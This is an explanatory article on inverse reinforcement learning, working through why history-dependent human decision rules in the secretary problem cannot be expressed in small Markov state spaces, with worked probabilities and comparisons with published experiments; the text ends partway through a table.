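# Inferring Rewards from Short Observations of History-Dependent Decision Rules, and the Limits of Markov State Spaces

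## Inverse reinforcement learning and the Markov assumption

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent, such as a driver, an animal or a robot, wants by observing what it does. An observer records the situations the agent met and the choices it made, then looks for a reward function that would explain those choices. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each situation or choice. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) describes uses including teaching a helicopter advanced manoeuvres from a pilot's flights and predicting the routes of taxis.

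Most of this work assumes that an agent's choice depends on its present situation and not on how it got there. People often violate this assumption. A driver who has sat behind two slow lorries may overtake the third sooner than the first, even on the same stretch of road. An observer who watches for only a minute may miss the first two lorries.

### A decision problem with two states

The usual model of the agent is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. Take a person who checks the fridge every evening. The states are "milk" and "no milk", and the actions are going to the shop and staying in. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. A trip to the shop guarantees milk tomorrow, staying in with milk leaves an even chance that it lasts, and staying in without milk changes nothing.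 The reward is 3 for a day with milk and 0 for a day without, less 1 for any trip. The discount factor γ sets how much less a later reward counts. Here it is 0.5, so a reward tomorrow is worth half the same reward today. (Few people discount that steeply, but it keeps the sums short.)

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. One obvious policy is to shop when the milk has run out and stay in otherwise. The value of a policy in a state, V(s), is the expected sum of all rewards from then on, with a reward t days away multiplied by γ to the power t. Splitting off the first day gives two equations:

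V(milk) = 3 + 0.5 × [0.5 × V(milk) + 0.5 × V(no milk)]

V(no milk) = −1 + 0.5 × V(milk)

The solution is 4.4 with milk and 1.2 without. The action value Q(s,a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s once and follows the policy afterwards.

| State | Action | Reward today | Tomorrow | Q(s,a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | Stay in | 3 | Milk or no milk, even chance | 4.4 |
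| Milk | Shop | 2 | Milk | 4.2 |
| No milk | Stay in | 0 | No milk | 0.6 |
| No milk | Shop | −1 | Milk | 1.2 |

In both states the policy already takes the action with the higher Q, which makes it optimal.

### The inverse problem and its many answers

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a good policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied the inverse problem of finding an agent's reward from its optimal behaviour, given the states, actions and transition probabilities. The behaviour may come as a complete policy or, more realistically, as a set of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions.

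The trouble they ran into straight away is that many rewards fit. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, since no choice is then better than any other. Their condition for optimality makes this plain. For a policy that always takes action a₁, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets it out, the rewards R of the states must satisfy, for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

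in every entry. P_a is the table of transition probabilities under action a, and (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R works out to the list of state values. So the condition compares the value the agent can expect tomorrow after a₁ with the value it can expect after a. A zero R passes with equality, and so does any R that is the same in all states.

More plausible rewards are ambiguous too. Suppose the observer knows the shopper's whole policy and that the reward is some amount m for each day with milk, minus some penalty c for each trip. The policy is optimal for every c between a quarter of m and two thirds of m. If m is 3, c could be anything from 0.75 to 2, so the observer couldn't distinguish a shopper who barely minds the trips from one who hates them.

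Other ambiguities remain whatever form the reward takes. Arora and Doshi point out that affine changes of the reward, such as doubling it or adding a constant, do not change the optimal policy, though adding a constant is safe only if the agent cannot change how long the process lasts. Gleave and Toyer (2022) add potential shaping, which assigns each state a number Φ and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) to every day's reward. Along any trajectory the additions cancel, apart from a starting term that no action can affect. Suppose Φ is 2 with milk and 0 without. The reward for shopping on an evening without milk then goes from −1 to 0, so the person no longer seems to mind the trip, although all their choices are the same as before. A longer record would not help, because this is a problem of identifiability, the extent to which unlimited data would narrow the possible rewards.

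To get any further, the observer has to assume something about how the agent's choices depend on its reward. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), most IRL algorithms use one of three assumptions: the agent is optimal; it is Boltzmann-rational, choosing actions with probability that rises exponentially with their value, so that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones; or it maximises causal entropy, which amounts to pursuing the reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. These assumptions treat mistakes quite differently, but under all three the probability of an action depends only on the present state, except that an optimal agent might use the past to break ties.

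### Where history can enter

An environment has the Markov property if the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. Suresh, in *A Primer on Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives a broader version, in which the agent's history does not affect "the policy or transition function", but the equation that follows covers only the transition function. That the policy does not depend on history is a separate assumption, which can fail even when the equation holds.

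History can in fact enter in three places, and the shopper can illustrate each.

The environment's dynamics may depend on history. If the shop delivers two days after an order, whether milk arrives tomorrow depends on whether the person ordered it yesterday, and the state "no milk" does not record that. *Acting in Delayed Environments* (2021) treats the general case of actions with delayed effects.

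The reward may depend on history. For example, milk might be worth 3 on the first day after a shortage and only 1 on later days, because the person tires of it. Gimbert's *Pure Stationary Optimal Strategies in Markov Decision Processes* studies payoffs that can depend on the whole run of events. Gimbert calls a payoff "positional" if every MDP with that payoff has an optimal strategy that depends only on the present state. Discounted sums of Markov rewards are positional, but payoffs built from history-dependent rewards need not be.

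Finally, the agent's decision rule may depend on history. Suppose the person never goes shopping on the first evening without milk and always goes on the second. The fridge works as before and the value of milk is unchanged, but the person acts differently in the same state, "no milk". A Markov policy, which chooses an action from the present state alone, cannot produce this behaviour. It can randomise when there is no milk, but it must use the same odds each evening.

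The decision rule is the most awkward of these places for inferring what people want. An observer can test a model of the shop's deliveries against what the shop actually does, but the rule is in the person's head, so IRL has to assume one before it can infer anything from the person's choices.

### Why an optimal agent needs no memory

One good reason IRL rarely considers rules with memory is that memory doesn't help the agent when the environment and the reward are both Markov. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Reinforcement Learning* that a discounted MDP always has a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and is optimal from every starting state, even compared with all policies that use memory or randomness.

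The proof compares two agents that have reached the same state by different routes. The second can follow any plan available to the first by acting as if it had the first one's past. Neither the environment's later behavior nor the remaining rewards depend on which route an agent took, so the best achievable value from that state is a single number, V*(s). An agent that always takes the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted V* of the next state is therefore optimal. Lecture notes from Georgia Tech show that the same argument works for a fixed number of steps, except that V* then also depends on how many steps remain, so the agent needs to know the time but not its history.

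RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem* derives the result in a different way that reveals more about the inverse problem. It uses the occupancy measure, which is the expected number of times a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. The value of a policy is the sum of these counts times the rewards. For any rule, however much memory it uses, some Markov policy has the same occupancy measure from a given start. In each state, this Markov policy takes each action as often as the original rule does there, on discounted average.

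This applies to the person who starts with milk and, once it runs out, waits one evening before shopping. Each evening of staying in without milk is followed by an evening of shopping, which has half the weight because it comes one day later. The matching Markov policy therefore shops with probability one third whenever there is no milk. Both policies are worth about 4.18 from a full fridge, compared with 4.4 for the optimal policy, and their values would also be equal under any other reward on these states and actions. Their behavior differs, however, because the original person always shops on the second evening without milk, while someone following the Markov policy shops on the first evening with probability one third and on neither of the first two with probability four ninths.

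This difference can be ignored when finding a good policy, but it matters when inferring a reward, because the observer sees individual choices in a particular order, and often only a few of them. Although the theorem shows that memory is never needed to act optimally, it gives no reason to expect that agents, particularly humans, act without it.

### Suboptimal and history-dependent are different things

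The person who waits an evening both uses memory and does worse than they could, but a person can do either without the other.

A procrastinator described by Steinhardt and Evans is an example of a suboptimal agent without memory. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task. A fully rational agent would do it on the first day or not at all, because the work is equally unpleasant on any day and the reward is slightly larger for finishing early. Alice cares about the task but leaves it to the last possible day. A standard explanation is hyperbolic discounting, which gives too much weight to near-term unpleasantness. On that account, her choice each day depends only on how many days remain and whether the task is done. If the state includes both facts, her decision rule is Markov but still not optimal.

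Robbins' problem is the opposite case. It is related to the secretary problem, in which an employer sees applicants one at a time and must accept or reject each on the spot. In Robbins' problem, the employer sees n scores one at a time, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and must choose one without going back. The aim is to minimise the expected rank of the chosen score among all n, where rank 1 is the best. Herbert Robbins posed the problem at a conference in 1990, and it has not been fully solved.

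Suppose there are three applicants, higher scores are better, and the second applicant scores 0.45, the best so far. Accepting gives an expected rank of 1.55, since the third applicant has a 0.55 chance of being better. Rejecting means taking the third, whose expected rank is 1 plus the chance of scoring below 0.45 plus the chance of scoring below the first applicant. If the first scored 0.40, that comes to 1.85, and the employer should accept. If the first scored 0.05, it comes to 1.50, and the employer should reject. The second applicant's score and standing and the stage of the search are the same in both cases. Only the first applicant's score differs. The employer can no longer choose the first applicant, but that score still matters because a weaker first applicant is more likely to rank below the third.

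For larger n, Brice, Bruss and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithms for Robbins' Problem using Markov Decision Processes*, explain that optimal decisions require the full set of past scores, though not their order. Goldenshluger and Malinovsky (2026), in *On optimal stopping problems with full information and rank-dependent reward*, give the general form of the optimal rule, which is to stop as soon as the present score's expected rank is at least as good as the expected rank from continuing. The expected rank from continuing depends on every score seen so far. The limiting value as n grows is still unknown. Gnedin (2007), in *Optimal Stopping with Rank-Dependent Loss*, concluded that the full dependence persists in the limit, but Brice and colleagues regard that as a result about a related continuous-time version and consider the original question unsettled.

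Remembering all past scores improves the result only modestly. A simple threshold rule that ignores them achieves an expected rank of about 2.33 for large n, and no rule can get below about 1.91. Brice and colleagues calculated that remembering only the two or three best scores does nearly as well as remembering everything. Goldenshluger and Malinovsky got discouraging results from a similar shortcut, keeping three or five scores in their own recursion, so the amount of memory needed may depend on the method of computation.

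This is consistent with the theorem about optimal policies. Brice and colleagues define the state as the set of past scores, which makes Robbins' problem an ordinary MDP with uncountably many states, and the optimal rule is then a Markov policy. Whether a rule counts as history-dependent therefore depends on the state space. An observer who records only the stage, the present score and its standing would see a perfect player make different choices in what looks like the same situation, and could easily mistake the differences for noise.

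### Why the question arose in AI alignment

When an observer uses IRL to copy an expert pilot, treating the pilot as close to optimal is a fair approximation. Some researchers, most notably Stuart Russell, also proposed IRL as a way for machines to learn human values, as part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. This use depends far more on the assumed link between reward and behaviour, because nobody can check the inferred reward against a person's true reward function. According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell had themselves identified suboptimal behaviour as a problem for later work.

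Human behaviour is suboptimal and depends on history. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who keeps forgetting a password and resetting it, which might lead an IRL algorithm to infer that the person intends to reset passwords. They also expect most of the available data to be short snapshots of many people, with few long records of any one person. A snapshot can begin after the event that explains a choice and end before the person's goal becomes clear.

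## The secretary problem and the rules people follow in it

In the secretary problem, an employer interviews N applicants in random order and wants to hire the best one. The employer must accept or reject each applicant right after the interview, knowing only how that applicant ranks among those seen so far. Unlike in Robbins' problem, the employer sees no scores. Rejected applicants never come back, accepted ones never refuse, and an employer who reaches the last applicant has to hire them. Hiring anyone but the best applicant, even the second best, counts as failure.

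*Progressive stopping heuristics that excel in individual and competitive sequential search* (Rapoport, Seale and Spiliopoulos, 2022) traces the secretary problem to a 1960 column in *Scientific American* and its first scientific solution to 1961. The problem is a convenient test for IRL because its goal is explicit and its best rule is known exactly, so researchers can compare people's choices with the best ones. Qiao and Beling used it to test IRL in 2013.

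### Why the best rule is a cutoff

A candidate is an applicant who is better than everyone before them. Nobody else is worth accepting, since the employer has already rejected someone better.

A candidate in position i is the best of all N applicants with probability i/N, because that is the chance that the best applicant is among the first i. Accepting a candidate therefore becomes more attractive as the search goes on, while rejecting one never becomes more attractive, because an employer can always ignore the next applicant and be as well off as an employer one step further along. The order of the earlier applicants doesn't matter, since it gives no information about which later ones will be candidates. So once accepting is the better choice, it remains so, and the best rule is a cutoff rule, which rejects a fixed number of applicants and then accepts the next candidate.

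Suppose the employer rejects the first r applicants, and the best of all is in some later position i. The employer gets as far as position i only if the best of the i − 1 earlier applicants was among the first r, since otherwise someone else already has the job. That has probability r/(i − 1). The best applicant is equally likely to be in any position, so the chance of success is

P(r) = (r/N) × [1/r + 1/(r+1) + … + 1/(N−1)]

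The same sum gives the best r. An employer facing a candidate in position i wins with probability i/N by accepting, and with probability (i/N) × [1/i + … + 1/(N−1)] by waiting for the next candidate. The employer should therefore accept a candidate once the sum in brackets falls below 1. With ten applicants, the sum is 1.33 in position 3 and 0.996 in position 4, so the employer should reject the first three applicants and take the next candidate.

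With 50 applicants, the best rule rejects the first 18 and succeeds with probability 0.3743. With 100, it rejects the first 37 and the probability is 0.3710. (One table in Rapoport and colleagues has 0.369 for 100 applicants, but their formula gives 0.371.) For large N, the sum is close to the natural logarithm of N/r. If x is r/N, the chance of success is about x × ln(1/x), which is highest when x is 1/e. As N grows, both the fraction to reject and the chance of success approach 1/e, or about 0.368.

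A poor choice of cutoff only slightly lowers the chance of hiring the best applicant. With 80 applicants, the best cutoff is 29, which succeeds 37.2% of the time, but cutoffs of 20 and 40 both succeed about 35% of the time. An employer who judged by results alone would need thousands of searches to notice the difference.

### Three rules of thumb

People rarely work out the best cutoff, but Rapoport and colleagues describe three simple rules that people use in experiments. The first is the cutoff rule, with whatever cutoff the person chooses. The successive non-candidate rule accepts the first candidate who follows at least k non-candidates in a row. The candidate count rule accepts the m-th candidate, regardless of position.

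Here is one search with ten applicants. The employer can see every column except the second.

| Position | Rank among all ten | Rank so far | Candidate? | Non-candidates in a row just before | Candidates so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | No | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | No | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | No | 0 | 3 |
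| 7 | 8 | 6 | No | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | No | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | No | 1 | 4 |

A cutoff rule that rejects the first three applicants passes over the candidates in positions 1 and 3 and hires the one in position 5, who is second best overall. A successive non-candidate rule with k = 2 rejects the applicant in position 5 because only one non-candidate came just before. It hires the applicant in position 8, who follows two non-candidates in a row and is the best of the ten. A candidate count rule with m = 2 hires the applicant in position 3, who is fourth best.

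The winner here did better by luck, since the cutoff of three is the best possible rule for ten applicants. An observer could also easily confuse the rules. With m = 3, the candidate count rule would have made all the same decisions as the cutoff rule and hired the applicant in position 5.

The employer can apply the cutoff rule knowing only the current applicant's position and whether that applicant is a candidate. The other two rules also depend on which earlier applicants were candidates, so they are hard to capture with a small Markov model.

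Stein, Seale and Rapoport (2003), in *Analysis of heuristic solutions to the best choice problem*, compared the three classes of rule with the optimal policy. Direct calculation for 80 applicants, with each rule at its best setting, gives these chances of success:

| Rule | Best setting for N = 80 | Chance of hiring the best |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | Reject 29 | 37.2% |
| Successive non-candidate | k = 15 | 35.2% |
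| Candidate count | m = 5 | 21.7% |

The successive non-candidate rule does nearly as well as the best rule, even though it doesn't keep track of position. Long runs without a candidate are rare early in the search and common later. After position 5, the chance that the next fifteen applicants are all non-candidates is 5/20, or a quarter. After position 30, it is 30/45, or two thirds. Waiting for a long run is therefore a rough way of waiting until enough applicants have gone by.

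The candidate count rule has no such safeguard. The best applicant is the last candidate to appear, so the rule succeeds when exactly m candidates appear. It can also succeed with fewer than m candidates if the last applicant, whom it is forced to hire, is the best. The expected number of candidates among 80 applicants is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/80, or about 5, but the actual number is exactly 5 only 21.4% of the time. With m = 5, the forced hire adds another 0.3 percentage points to the success rate. The rule still does far better than picking at random, which succeeds once in 80 searches on average.

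### What people do when they see only ranks

Seale and Rapoport (1997), in *Sequential Decision Making with Relative Ranks*, tested people on the standard problem. Participants saw rankings instead of scores, so they could not learn across searches what a good score looked like. *Simple Threshold Rules Solve Explore/Exploit Trade-offs in a Resource Accumulation Search Task* (Sang, Todd and colleagues, 2020) reports that these participants made 100 searches with 40 applicants each and most often appeared to follow a cutoff rule. They hired the best applicant in 30% of searches, compared with 37.6% for the best rule.

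Sang and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to stopping too early. Early stopping is unlikely to explain all of it. The best cutoff for 40 applicants is 15, and someone who applied a cutoff rule without error would have to lower the cutoff to 6 before their win rate fell to 30%. Some participants were probably also inconsistent or followed one of the weaker rules.

Researchers disagree about whether these people learned. Sang and colleagues report that success rose from 26% in the first 50 searches to 35% in the second 50, largely because participants searched longer. Rapoport and colleagues, two of whom ran the original experiment, write that there was no evidence of learning in it. The disagreement is substantive, because a rise to 35% would have brought participants close to the optimum, and it leaves open how much people can learn from ranks alone.

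### What people do when they see values

In *Learning When to Stop Searching*, Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger online experiment in which 6,537 people played 48,336 games. Each game had 7 or 15 boxes containing different amounts of money, and a player won by stopping at the box with the largest amount. Players saw the actual amounts. They did not know how the amounts were distributed, but the distribution stayed the same from game to game, so they could learn it. Players received no money for winning.

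When a player sees the values and knows their distribution, the best rule is to accept a box if it is the best so far and exceeds a critical value that depends only on how many boxes are left. With one box left, the critical value is the median, because an amount above the median is more likely than not to beat the last box. In a seven-box game, the first box is worth accepting only if it is above roughly the 88th percentile. This rule wins 62.2% of seven-box games and 59.9% of fifteen-box games, while the best rule that uses only ranks wins about 41% and 39%.

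In their first games, players won less often than the best rank-only rule would have, but they caught up with it by about the second game. Over the first ten games their success rate rose by about 25 percentage points, to within five to ten points of the maximum. Goldstein and colleagues found much the same improvement among people who played at least seven games, which suggests that most of it came from learning rather than from better players playing for longer.

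Goldstein and colleagues also compared several models of how players decided. A threshold model, with a separate critical value for each box and some random error, did best in most games after the first. By a player's fifth game, the estimated critical values were close to optimal. In first games, a cruder model did best, in which the chance of accepting a candidate depends on its position, not its value. For first games with seven boxes, the data favoured this model over the cutoff rule by a factor of 10²¹, and over the candidate count rule by 10⁴⁰. After the first game, the candidate count rule did worst of all the models.

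Those factors do not show that hardly anyone used a cutoff rule in the first game. Goldstein and colleagues fitted each model to all the players at once, so their cutoff rule had a single cutoff for everybody. If each player had used a different cutoff, the group would have looked like the cruder model, in which the chance of stopping changes from one position to the next. Goldstein and colleagues did not test the successive non-candidate rule.

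The experiment also showed that a player's history affected later decisions. Some players passed over a box they should have accepted in their first game and won anyway. In the second game, they were less willing to stop than players who had made the same mistake and lost. Among players who stopped too early in the first game, those who won were more willing to stop early again than those who lost. These differences had faded by the fifth game. Data from the second game alone would not have shown why the players differed.

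### How far the two experiments disagree

The experiments appear to conflict both on the rule people use and on whether they learn. Much of this is because the tasks differed. Participants who saw only ranks could not have used a threshold on values, and they had no distribution to learn. The two papers also report opposite changes in behaviour. According to Sang and colleagues, people who saw ranks did better by searching longer. Players who saw values came to open about a quarter to a third of a box fewer, on average, over their first eight games, because someone who recognises an exceptional amount has no need to see more boxes.

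However, people do not always learn when they are shown values. Goldstein and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Campbell and Lee that found no learning, even with values, extra feedback and financial rewards. Its participants already knew the distribution, and each condition had only 12 to 14 people. The study also compared blocks of 40 games, which could easily hide an improvement that happens mostly in the first ten games.

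The evidence that people use the three rules therefore comes mainly from experiments with ranks, the version of the problem in which the cutoff rule is optimal. Goldstein and colleagues' results suggest that people may not keep to the same rules when they have more information or more practice.

### What people want when they stop early

Stopping early can be a mistake, but it can also be right for someone with a slightly different goal. Suppose each interview is a little tedious, and avoiding one is worth half a percent of the value of hiring the best applicant. With 40 applicants, the best cutoff then falls from 15 to 11. Telling participants that only the best applicant counts cannot make them indifferent to the time the task takes.

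An employer may also value hiring someone good who isn't the best. Suppose the payoff is the score of the person hired, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the employer learns only whether each applicant is the best so far. The best rule is still a cutoff rule, but with 100 applicants it rejects the first 9 instead of the first 37. An employer who rejects the first 9 could be hasty and want only the best applicant, or be perfectly rational and want a high score.

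Caring about quality is unlikely to explain all early stopping. In *Sequential Observation and Selection with Rank-Dependent Payoffs*, Bearden, Rapoport and Murphy (2006) ran two experiments in which the payoff rose with the quality of the applicant hired, and participants still stopped earlier than the best rule for that payoff. They may have wanted to avoid more searching, or they may have followed a poor rule. The decision to stop does not by itself distinguish between these explanations.

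People with the same goal can make different choices, just as people with different goals can make the same one. Suppose three employers each interview 80 applicants and want only to hire the best. One rejects the first 29 applicants and takes the next candidate, another takes the first candidate to appear after fifteen non-candidates in a row, and the third takes the fifth candidate. The third will succeed much less often than the others and will sometimes hire an applicant they would have rejected. But all three have the same reward function, which is 1 for hiring the best applicant and 0 for hiring anyone else.

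## Why a small Markov model cannot express these rules

To apply IRL to any of these employers, an observer must first write the secretary problem as an MDP, which means deciding what the state includes. Qiao and Beling (2013), in *Recognition of Agents Based on Observation of Their Sequential Behavior*, chose almost the smallest possible state, the position of the current candidate. That state is enough to express the best rule, but not the successive non-candidate rule or the candidate count rule.

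### The secretary problem as a Markov decision process

No employer has a reason to accept a non-candidate, so Qiao and Beling's model leaves non-candidates out and jumps from one candidate to the next. State s means that the applicant in position s is a candidate. With N applicants there are N states, and in each the employer can accept or reject. An employer who accepts stays in state s forever, which is the model's way of ending the search. An employer who rejects moves to the next candidate, who is in position j with probability

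s / (j(j − 1)), for every j greater than s.

The formula follows from two facts about applicants in random order. The applicant in position i is a candidate with probability 1/i, because the best of the first i is equally likely to be in any of the i positions. These events are also independent, since the order of the earlier applicants among themselves gives no clue to whether the next one beats them all. For the next candidate after s to be in position j, everyone between the two must be a non-candidate and the applicant in position j must be a candidate. The probability is

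[s/(s+1)] × [(s+1)/(s+2)] × … × [(j−2)/(j−1)] × 1/j

and almost everything cancels, leaving s/(j − 1) × 1/j. (If j is s + 1, there is nobody in between and only the last factor remains.) *Extremal processes, secretary problems and the 1/e law* has an equivalent result, that the next candidate after position i comes later than position j with probability i/j. The difference between i/(j − 1) and i/j is the same formula.

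With ten applicants, an employer who rejects a candidate in position 3 meets the next one in position 4 with probability 0.25, in position 5 with probability 0.15 and in position 10 with probability 0.03. The probabilities for positions 4 to 10 add up to 0.7. For a candidate in position s among N applicants, they add up to 1 − s/N. The remaining s/N is the probability that no later candidate appears because the applicant in position s was the best of all.

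As Puterman and Chan explain in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (2022), the probabilities of the next states in an MDP must add up to 1. A complete model therefore needs one more state, which Qiao and Beling do not list, for searches that run out of candidates and end with the forced hire of the last applicant. Their printed formula also allows j to equal s, which must be a slip. With 80 applicants, the probabilities after a rejection in state 2 would then add up to 1.975, and in state 1 the formula would divide by zero.

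One step in this model is one candidate, not one interview. Moving from position 3 takes one step whether the next position is 4 or 60, so the model discounts both delays equally.

The environment is Markov. *The secretary problem*, a review, credits Dynkin (1963) with observing that the candidates' positions form a Markov chain, in which the next candidate's position depends only on the present one's. Any cutoff rule, well chosen or not, is a function of s, so if every employer used one, the small model could represent all their decisions.

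### Two histories that end in the same state

Suppose two searches both reach a candidate in position 6. The earlier candidates were in positions 1 and 3 in search A, and in positions 1, 3 and 5 in search B.

| | Search A | Search B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates so far | 1, 3, 6 | 1, 3, 5, 6 |
| State | 6 | 6 |
| Non-candidates just before position 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Number of candidates so far | 3 | 4 |
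| Successive non-candidate rule, k = 2 | Accept | Reject |
| Accept the fourth candidate | Reject | Accept |

Both searches reach position 6 under either rule, so an employer following either one would face this decision. A Markov policy on Qiao and Beling's states has one probability of accepting in state 6. To match the successive non-candidate rule, that probability would have to be 1 in search A and 0 in search B, and the other rule would require the reverse. One probability cannot be both 0 and 1, so no Markov policy on these states can reproduce either rule, even if it randomises.

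These histories are not especially rare. On average, the first six applicants match the pattern in search A once in 60 searches and the pattern in search B once in 240.

Qiao and Beling make the claim for "general parameters", and there are a few exceptions. The first applicant is always a candidate, so "accept the second candidate" means rejecting in state 1 and accepting in any other state. That is a Markov policy, the same as a cutoff rule with a cutoff of 1. "Accept the third candidate" is not a Markov policy, because a candidate in position 3 is the third if the applicant in position 2 was also a candidate, and otherwise only the second. The successive non-candidate rule with k = 1 is not Markov either, because it accepts a candidate in position 3 only if the applicant in position 2 was not a candidate.

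Qiao and Beling call the state space "wholly inadequate" for these two rules and say that a state space that can express all three exists but is exponentially larger. They fitted the small model anyway to find out whether they could still use the inferred rewards to tell different decision makers apart.

The missing information is often in the data, even though it is not in the state. A trajectory recorded in this model lists every candidate's position from the start of the search, so an observer can count the candidates and use their positions to work out how many non-candidates came between them. To count the candidates, though, the observer must have watched from the start. Someone who joined search B at position 5 would know that no non-candidate came between the last two candidates, but not that the candidate in position 6 was the fourth.

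### Giving the policy a clock

Qiao and Beling define a policy as a function of the state only, but textbooks often define a Markov policy more broadly. Feinberg (2025), in *On Pioneering Works of Albert Shiryaev on Markov Decision Processes*, lets it depend on the time as well as the state, and calls a policy "stationary" if it depends on the state alone. In this model, each time step is one candidate, so "accept the fourth candidate" is the same as "accept at step four". That rule is a Markov policy in Feinberg's sense, but Qiao and Beling's model cannot express it this way because its policies cannot depend on the step number.

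Even together, the state and the clock would not determine what the successive non-candidate rule does, because the rule also depends on the previous candidate's position. With k = 2 again, a search with candidates in positions 1, 2 and 5 and a search with candidates in positions 1, 3 and 5 are both in state 5 at step three. The rule accepts in the first search, where two non-candidates came just before, and rejects in the second, where only one did.

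Puterman and Chan point out that, even in an MDP, an agent whose rule uses the past can produce a sequence of states that is not a Markov chain. In the secretary problem, for example, whether a search continues beyond position 6 can depend on what happened in positions 2 to 5.

### A Markov policy with the same frequencies

No Markov policy makes the same choices as these rules, but for each rule, some Markov policy makes each choice in each state as often as the rule does. This follows from the occupancy-measure theorem, which also explains why an optimal agent needs no memory. The proof averages the rule's choices over the histories that lead to each state, so an observer who sees only these averages can't tell how the choices depend on history.

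Derman and Strauch (1966) give an early version in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*. They start with any rule, however it uses the past, and build a new one that depends only on the time and the current state. If the original rule chooses some action in 30% of the runs that are in state j at time t, the new rule chooses that action with probability 0.3 in state j at time t.

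The proof is by induction on time. Both rules begin in the same state. If they have the same probability of being in each state and taking each action at time t, they also have the same probability of being in each state at time t + 1, because the next state depends only on the current state and action. The new rule is built to match the original rule's action probabilities in each state at each time, so the two also agree on actions at time t + 1. *Markovian Policy* (Mansour, 1999) gives the same argument in the notation textbooks now use.

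For the secretary problem it is easy to remove the clock too, since a search visits each state at most once and always in increasing order. Let q(s) be the probability that a search under the original rule reaches a candidate in position s, and a(s) the probability that it reaches that candidate and accepts. The matching Markov policy accepts in state s with probability a(s)/q(s). Both start in state 1. For later states,

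q(s) = the sum, over all i less than s, of [q(i) − a(i)] × i/(s(s − 1)),

because the employer must have rejected some earlier candidate i and then met the next one in position s. If the two policies agree on q and a for every earlier position, they also agree on q(s), and the choice of acceptance probability makes them agree on a(s).

The theorem holds much more widely. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits a proof for discounted problems to Borkar (1988). *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) states a version for undiscounted processes that are sure to end and attributes it to Feinberg and Rothblum. These processes include the secretary problem.

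When a process runs forever without discounting, the long-run share of time that a rule with memory spends in each state may never converge, so *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) defines occupancy measures only for policies where it does. Derman and Strauch also cite examples in which a rule with memory achieves long-run frequencies that no policy based on the state alone can reproduce. Secretary searches avoid both difficulties because they end.

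The matching policy usually has to be random, even if the original rule is deterministic. In *The Return Function*, Mansour remarks that the theorem would fail for deterministic policies, since randomness lets a single state stand in for many histories. In state 6, the successive non-candidate rule with k = 2 accepts after some histories and rejects after others. The matching policy accepts there with probability 36/49 (about 0.73), the proportion of searches reaching state 6 in which the rule accepts there.

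If a rule and a Markov policy have the same discounted occupancy measure, IRL methods that work from frequencies can distinguish them only through chance variation in the sample. One of Qiao and Beling's methods describes each agent by its feature expectations, which are discounted averages of the states it visited. Another, called PROJ, looks for a reward whose policy has feature expectations close to the agent's. Both methods are limited in this way because the rule and the Markov policy also have the same feature expectations.

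Qiao and Beling's method fits observed actions by multiplying together the probability of each action given its state. The result depends only on how often each action occurred in each state, even though the observer supplies whole trajectories. The observer could cut the trajectories into single decisions and shuffle them without changing the answer. With enough data, the frequencies of these decisions approach the occupancy measure, so the method infers the same reward from the history-dependent rule and from its Markov match.

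### What "accept the third candidate" looks like

The following example uses the small model to interpret one simple rule. The calculation is original, not taken from Qiao and Beling or another published source. Under the rule, the employer accepts the third candidate. Accepting a candidate ends the search, and rewards are not discounted.

Under this rule, when the employer reaches a candidate in position t > 1, they have already seen either one or two candidates, including the first applicant. If they have seen one, the current candidate is the second and the employer rejects. If they have seen two, the current candidate is the third and the employer accepts. They cannot have seen three, because they would have hired the third and ended the search.

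The probability that the applicants in positions 2 to t − 1 include no candidates is

1/2 × 2/3 × … × (t−2)/(t−1) = 1/(t − 1).

To make the applicant in position i the only candidate among them, replace that applicant's factor of (i − 1)/i with 1/i, which divides the product by i − 1. Adding this up for every i from 2 to t − 1 gives H/(t − 1), where

H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(t − 2).

So for each search in which the employer rejects the applicant in position t, there are H in which the employer accepts. The matching Markov policy accepts with probability H/(1 + H), which is 0.50 in position 3, 0.60 in position 4, 0.73 in position 10 and 0.83 in position 80. The last figure assumes the search is long enough that the employer isn't forced to hire the applicant in position 80.

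The employer never acts at random, but an observer using the small model would see one who accepts a candidate in position 10 about 73% of the time. The usual explanation for such a pattern is noise. If the observer assumes that the employer is Boltzmann-rational, the log odds of accepting measure how much more the employer values accepting than rejecting. The odds are H to 1, so the apparent advantage of accepting is ln H. *Behavior Pattern Recognition using A New Representation Model* (Qiao and Beling, 2013) uses this form of the assumption. A later version of the paper multiplies all values by a constant β, which would change the advantage to (ln H)/β but not change its sign.

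The table compares this apparent advantage with the true chances of hiring the best of 80 applicants. The last column assumes that the employer uses the best possible rule after rejecting.

| Position | Match accepts with probability | Apparent advantage of accepting (ln H) | Chance of success if accepting | Chance of success if waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
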